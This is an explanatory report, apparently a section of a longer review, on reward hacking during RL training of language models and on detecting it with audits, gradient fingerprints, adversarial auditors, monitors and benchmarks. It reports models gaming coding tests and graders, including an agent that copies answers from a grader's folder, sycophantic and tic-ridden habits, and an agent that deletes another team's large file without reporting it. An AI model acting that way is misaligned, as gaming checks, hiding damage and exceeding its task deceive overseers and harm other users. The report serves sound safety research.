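At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye in every turn, mostly when a user's message was unclear. This version received the most hearts, so a developer who looked only at user reactions would have chosen it.

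In the feedback data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, because people often left one at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues mention this to explain the hacking, but an auditor could have calculated it before training. The researchers had already checked the reward model for a length bias and found only a weak correlation of 0.10. Average length then changed by no more than 2%, so this early check had correctly ruled out a length problem.

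The data alone couldn't show how much weight would be too much, so Han and colleagues had to train several versions to find the weight at which the goodbyes became a nuisance. At a weight of 0.1 they found no visible reward hacking, although "bye" had become almost three times as common and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. The experiment supports checking the data first for the direction of a change, then running trials to see how serious the change becomes. The researchers trained on the best of four responses in repeated rounds, so with a different RL algorithm the goodbyes might have become a nuisance at another weight.

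### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that staff then checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which staff didn't find especially alarming.

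When the words became more common again with GPT-5.4, staff noticed that goblin mentions were concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times the average rate in other responses. Part of the difference could have come from Nerdy's prompt, which told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world.

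To look for a cause in training, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare responses generated during RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the responses with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

Auditors make much the same comparison when they compute a reward gap before RL. The comparison supports the view that a harmful habit can start with a preference already in the reward signal. The audit was quick because someone had already named the words to check and RL had produced responses to compare.

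Before RL, an auditor could have sampled the base policy with the Nerdy prompt and compared the wording of high-scoring and low-scoring responses. This might have revealed the goblins if the base policy mentioned them often enough, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it did.

Even an auditor who found the preference might have accepted it, because a reward for playful language is supposed to favor playful metaphors. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The goblins became annoying through repetition across many conversations, which an auditor could not have seen before training. This part of the case supports the view that developers have to monitor the effects of a reward signal during RL. OpenAI could have learned from an early audit which words to count during training, but probably not that they would become a problem.

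### Spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written with the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. For example, if mentions tripled from 1% to 3% with the prompt, they might also have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

Measuring reward gaps in an audit couldn't have predicted this, because the Nerdy reward didn't apply to the other prompts. But a policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one can change its responses to others.

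OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could make the habit more common. RL rewarded playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Staff then fine-tuned on responses the model had generated, which strengthened the habit. They found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

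GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions, removed the reward that favored creature words, and filtered such words from its training data.

An audit of the fine-tuning data could have interrupted this loop even if no one had thought to look for goblins. Auditors could have compared word frequencies in the model's responses with those in older data and investigated the words that had become much more common. OpenAI doesn't say whether it made such a comparison before training GPT-5.5.

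In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a habit will spread. They fine-tuned 120 copies of two small models, teaching each copy one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts. They then measured how much more often the habit appeared under its training prompt than under the others.

Habits tended to spread further when the model's internal activations before fine-tuning were similar under the training prompt and the default prompt. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how closely the habit stayed tied to that prompt was 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model. An auditor could therefore use this distance to estimate which prompts carry the greatest risk of spread, though Zhao and colleagues warn that it can't predict how much a habit will spread.

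Earlier training also affected how widely a habit spread across prompts. When the researchers taught a model to mention goblins under the default prompt and then repeated the training under another prompt, the difference in goblin mentions between that prompt and the rest fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points. This resembles OpenAI's loop, but it is partly expected, since the model had already learned the habit in the first round. A better sign that the first round affected later learning is that sycophancy taught afterwards also spread more widely, with the difference between prompts falling from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

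Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues also ran RL on programming problems in which the model could write its own test function. After training with a prompt for programmers, the model cheated in 49.8% of responses under that prompt and in 53.6% under one that prohibited cheating. Adding a KL penalty on changes to the model's responses under the default prompt kept the cheating rate at or below 0.2% under all four prompts tested and preserved most of the gain in accuracy. Developers can add this penalty without first identifying an exploit, but the experiment covered only one small model and one loophole.

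### What OpenAI's accounts can't establish

OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o failure changed within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, 2025, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The May 2 account added that the primary reward signal had been weakened and that several changes had combined to cause the failure. Neither gives the weights or scores of the reward signals, or results from a training run without the feedback reward, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed.

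OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters also wrote that the earlier version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. If the thumbs-based reward was new in the April update, as OpenAI says, it can't explain the earlier version's sycophancy.

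OpenAI has better evidence about the goblins, because it compared rewards directly and tracked the words with and without the Nerdy prompt. But it doesn't report repeating the training without the Nerdy reward, which would be the clearest test of the cause. The drop in goblins after it retired the personality in March 2026 is weak evidence about the reward, because retiring it also removed a prompt that encouraged playful language. OpenAI also doesn't say how many datasets it compared or how large the score differences were.

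Outsiders can do little to check such explanations. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, describes about an hour of testing GPT models with simple questions, shortly before OpenAI published its account. Asked for a favorite word starting with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. The post presents the results as evidence that RL from human feedback was not the cause. For GPT-4o, the commentator John Pressman, quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, complained that OpenAI had published too little to distinguish a deployment mistake from a much more serious failure.

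Both habits were also unusually easy for users to notice. *the goblins are the paperclips*, another LessWrong post, points out that anyone can search for a single noun, while a change in how a model frames uncertain claims is much harder to spot. Its author suspects that rewarded habits spread far more often than the public cases suggest. This is plausible, but two published failures can't show how common the problem is. They also can't show how often early audits prevent it, since companies have little reason to write about habits their models never learned.

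## What checks during and after training add, and what they cost

OpenAI dealt with both the sycophancy and the goblins only after the models had reached users. Developers who check the policy during RL can find such habits earlier, including ones that nobody thought to look for beforehand. But these checks also miss some problems, and they find a problem only after the policy has begun to learn it.

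### Comparing the reward with an outside measure

The simplest check is to compare the reward during training with an outside measure, as Baldo and colleagues did. The two can differ widely. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on math problems, with the correct answer to each hidden in its ID number. The model answered 67.9% of test problems correctly when the ID gave away the answer, but solved only 5.7% under a stricter test that also required a correct answer when the ID pointed to a wrong one.

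How soon the reward and true performance separate depends on the exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, true performance collapsed early and abruptly when a policy learned to game coding tests. With sycophancy, both rose together for a long time before they separated.

The outside measure has to be more trustworthy than the reward, and such measures are usually too slow or expensive to train on, but they can be used occasionally. Scoring 500 responses at each of 20 checkpoints takes 10,000 judgments, a tenth of the number needed to score every response in a run of 100,000. However, a falling score doesn't show which exploit the policy has found.

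### Reading the policy's responses

Identifying the exploit requires reading what the policy writes. Language models can do most of this reading, as in Dynalize. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways to catch coding agents that hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests helped very little.

Judges do worse when a response looks honest, as when a policy copies a leaked answer but still writes a plausible derivation. Wang, Pham and colleagues also leaked answers in coding problems, where a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge reached an F1 score of only about 10%. (F1 combines the share of hacks that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100% is perfect.) A frontier model would probably have done better, but the researchers did not use GPT-5 because having it judge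 every response would have been much more expensive.

Counts from such judges are best treated as minimums. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to read everything an agent thought and did during a test, and calls the resulting counts of cheating lower bounds because the model may miss some cases.

### Detectors that use gradients

Wang, Pham and colleagues tried to detect hidden hacks without relying on the text alone. Their method, GRIFT, uses gradients, which describe how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given response more likely. They expected honest solutions and hacks to produce different gradients even when the text looks similar. GRIFT works as follows:

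1. For each response, it computes the gradient in five of the model's layers and compresses it into a list of 1,024 numbers, the fingerprint.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups.
3. A strong language model reads 16 typical responses from each group, without knowing what the loophole is, and decides which group looks more honest.
4. Each response gets a score based on how close its fingerprint is to the center of each group.

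GRIFT reached an F1 score of about 80% on the coding problems and on a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles, where the policy could earn reward by guessing. TRACE, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning short to see whether the policy already has the answer, reached about 60%.

On the math problems, GRIFT detected hacking at step 5, the first checkpoint the researchers tested. Step 5 is early in the run, but by then about a fifth of the responses in even the more honest group were hacks. GRIFT always looks for two groups, so it also needs a reasonable mix of hacks and honest responses. Its score fell once more than 90% of responses were hacks. It would probably also do poorly at picking out a hack that appears once in a thousand responses, though the researchers did not test this.

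They also used GRIFT to repair a policy. They stopped RL before hacking took over, sampled new responses from that checkpoint and kept the ones with correct answers. They then removed the suspected hacks and fine-tuned the policy on the rest.

| Training | True accuracy on math | True accuracy on code |
|---|---|---|
| RL with leaked answers | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| The same RL, stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
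| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Stopped early, then fine-tuned on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| RL without leaked answers | 48.4% | 36.5% |

On math, stopping early helped much more than the repair did. The repaired policies were still 11 and 13 points behind policies trained without leaked answers. Some of this gap may be because the repaired policies had less RL. Still, a developer who noticed the answers in the prompts before training could have removed them and trained normally.

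### A detector trained against a hacker

GRIFT can analyze only what the policy writes. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) instead trains one model to search for exploits and another to recognize them.

In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns through RL to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by a small network called the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. Its examples of good responses are the ones raters preferred in the preference data. Its examples of exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than those, but for which the reward model's activations suggest that the score has little to do with what raters preferred. The Auditor keeps learning as the Hacker finds new exploits.

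In the second stage, the developer trains the actual policy with an adjusted reward:

new reward = reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ

The researchers set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length, and to 3 for code. In a test on responses with similarly high rewards, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, a reward of 0.9 would fall to about 0.71 for a typical genuine response and about 0.04 for a typical exploit. The formula works only with positive rewards, because moving a negative reward closer to zero would make an exploit more attractive.

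These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

ARA barely reduced the policy's helpfulness score, which was 78.6 compared with 79.2 after ordinary PPO. The policy also solved slightly more coding problems than it did after ordinary PPO.

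The third row is the most informative for deciding when to check. In this test, the researchers retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits before the main run and didn't use the Auditor. This achieved 64–85% of ARA's improvement over ordinary PPO, so much of the benefit came from the search for exploits, which a developer can complete before the main run. ARA also depends heavily on what the Hacker found earlier, because the Auditor doesn't change during the main run.

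This result is more encouraging for retraining than Baldo and colleagues' result with their counseling model, whose policy went on to hack the new reward model. One difference is that the ARA experiments measured only the rate of each targeted exploit afterwards, so they can't show whether the policy switched to other exploits.

The Auditor is much weaker on types of exploit it wasn't trained on. The researchers measured detection with the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random exploit as more suspicious than a random genuine response. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well, as did Auditors trained on length exploits and tested on sycophancy, with AUCs of 0.75–0.77. Auditors trained on coding exploits and tested on other types, or the reverse, reached only 0.55–0.62.

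The researchers acknowledge that ARA may also miss flaws that come from the preference data. If raters preferred flattery, the Auditor can learn to treat flattering responses as good. Someone reading the data before RL has a better chance of noticing that preference.

### A rare loophole and several ways to stop it

In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems with the run_tests() loophole, which also appears in the SimHack runs. Before RL, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its responses. It learned the exploit within about 80–100 steps, and after 200 steps it hacked in about 79% of its responses to new problems.

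An audit before training could have found this exploit, because the base policy already attempted it in 0.09% of responses. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that exploits emerge only during training. A sample of 3,300 responses from the base policy would have had about a 95% chance of containing at least one attempt, and a sample of 51,000, about as many as the training run generated, would have contained about 46. Anyone who read the code that ran the tests could also have seen that a solution could replace the tests.

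The researchers then compared two ways of using a monitor. One subtracts a penalty from the reward of each response the monitor flags, and the other, called screening, leaves flagged responses out of training. They tried four types of monitor: a perfect one, copies of it with random errors added, a linear probe on the policy's activations, and Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They ran each combination with three random seeds.

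With the perfect monitor, hacking stayed near 0% under the penalty and reached 0.9% under screening. Both versions solved more problems than a policy trained without the loophole. But a developer who can recognize every hack could usually fix the tests instead.

With imperfect monitors, the outcome depended heavily on the seed. Most runs ended either with almost no hacking or with hacking in 40–60% of responses:

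- A penalty based on a monitor that was right 90% of the time failed in one run.
- The probe was right only about 80% of the time, but a penalty based on it prevented hacking in every run. Screening with the same probe failed once.
- Haiku was right only about half the time during training, and screening with it failed in two runs out of three. A penalty based on its verdicts gave some protection, but the policy learned less about coding, probably because Haiku flagged many honest solutions.

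The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, telling the policy during training that the exploit was acceptable and hoping it wouldn't use the exploit without that instruction. Some of these runs ended with little hacking, but in others the policy learned the exploit almost completely.

The failure of the 90% monitor is easy to explain. A hack earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, and an honest wrong answer also earned 0.5. With one hack in ten getting through, the average reward for a hack was

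0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

Hacking therefore still earned a higher average reward than failing honestly. Raising the penalty from 3 points to 4 would lower that average to −0.1, but honest solutions that the monitor flagged by mistake would also lose more.

Three seeds are too few to rank the methods, but they show how misleading a single run can be. If a safeguard fails in one run out of three, a developer who tries it once has a two-in-three chance of seeing it succeed.

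### What late detection costs

By the time a monitor detects an exploit, other behavior may also have changed. When a Hacker was trained only to game coding tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36% to 59%, although nothing in its reward favored sycophancy. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites research at Anthropic in which a model that learned to hack coding environments also showed deception and sabotage in some other tests. In that research, misalignment began to increase around when successful hacks passed 2% of episodes. A monitor that raises an alarm only when hacking is common could miss the start of this change.

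The developer also has to decide how much of the run to discard. In experiments of the size Lambert describes, starting over halfway through would waste 5,000 to 50,000 GPU hours. Going back to a saved checkpoint wastes less, but the developer must first find one from before the policy learned the exploit.

Monitoring takes compute even if nothing goes wrong. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average runtime of 2.8 minutes per response for GRIFT. At that speed, fingerprinting 100,000 responses would take about 4,700 hours, so a developer would have to check only a sample. In the experiment with the run_tests() loophole, recording activations for the probe raised the compute for one run from about 12 GPU hours to about 17.5, though the researchers think they could make this much more efficient. Training in the ARA project took about 72 hours on eight GPUs.

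As with the sycophancy penalties, once a monitor's verdicts affect the reward, the policy can learn to pass the monitor's checks without behaving any better.

### Testing the finished model

Tests after training can use more realistic tasks and slower graders. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek long tasks with files and tools, such as cleaning data or searching logs. Every task could be solved honestly but also allowed shortcuts. In one task, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 had to extract records from a 50-megabyte log. It found the grader's folder and copied the answers in two steps, instead of the roughly eight needed to solve the task honestly.

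Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The gap between R1-Zero and its sibling DeepSeek-V3, described earlier, is too large to be chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly from their shared base model, while V3's later training relied mainly on fine-tuning. An auditor checking for exploits before R1-Zero's RL run would therefore have tested the base model, not V3, and might have measured a different exploit rate. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, but they differ in many other ways.

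A model that doesn't cheat on easier tasks may still cheat on harder ones. When the benchmark's tasks involved more data and tighter limits but offered the same shortcuts, all 13 models had higher exploit rates. The rates for the two Claude models that had never cheated rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Either increase alone is too small to be reliable, but the pattern across all 13 models is convincing.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

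Small differences in these scores mean little. Gray Swan repeated each scenario five times, so a rate of 0.8% is about one run in 125. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, but the tracker can't show what caused it because it doesn't test the models before RL.

Even the lowest cheating rate may be too high for agents that work all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%". An agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

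### Using the results in the next audit

A developer who finds an exploit by testing the finished model can stop the release, but the compute has already been used and the policy has already learned the exploit. If the model has already been released, users may have encountered the exploit too.

Its findings are still useful before the next RL run. Once evaluators have described an exploit, auditors can treat it like any other flagged behavior and use the recorded examples to build the detectors that SimHack and PRIME need.

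Some findings reveal a fault in the environment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that loopholes are a problem both for developers who design RL tasks and for evaluators who test models. A repair that works in a test may therefore work in training too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* restricted the agents' access to files, protected the grading code and checked intermediate steps more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. When the same o3 agent could no longer access the folder with the answers, it solved the log task honestly.

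These changes address only the exploits that evaluators can recognize. The benchmark identifies cheating with fixed rules, which could miss new strategies. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants hacks in coding tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This makes the planted hacks easier to count, but a low rate of using them doesn't show how many others an agent could find.

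Auditors should also look for the general fault behind a finding. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Before the next training run, a developer could search for every task that rewards a measurable result, such as free disk space, without checking what the agent damaged to achieve it.
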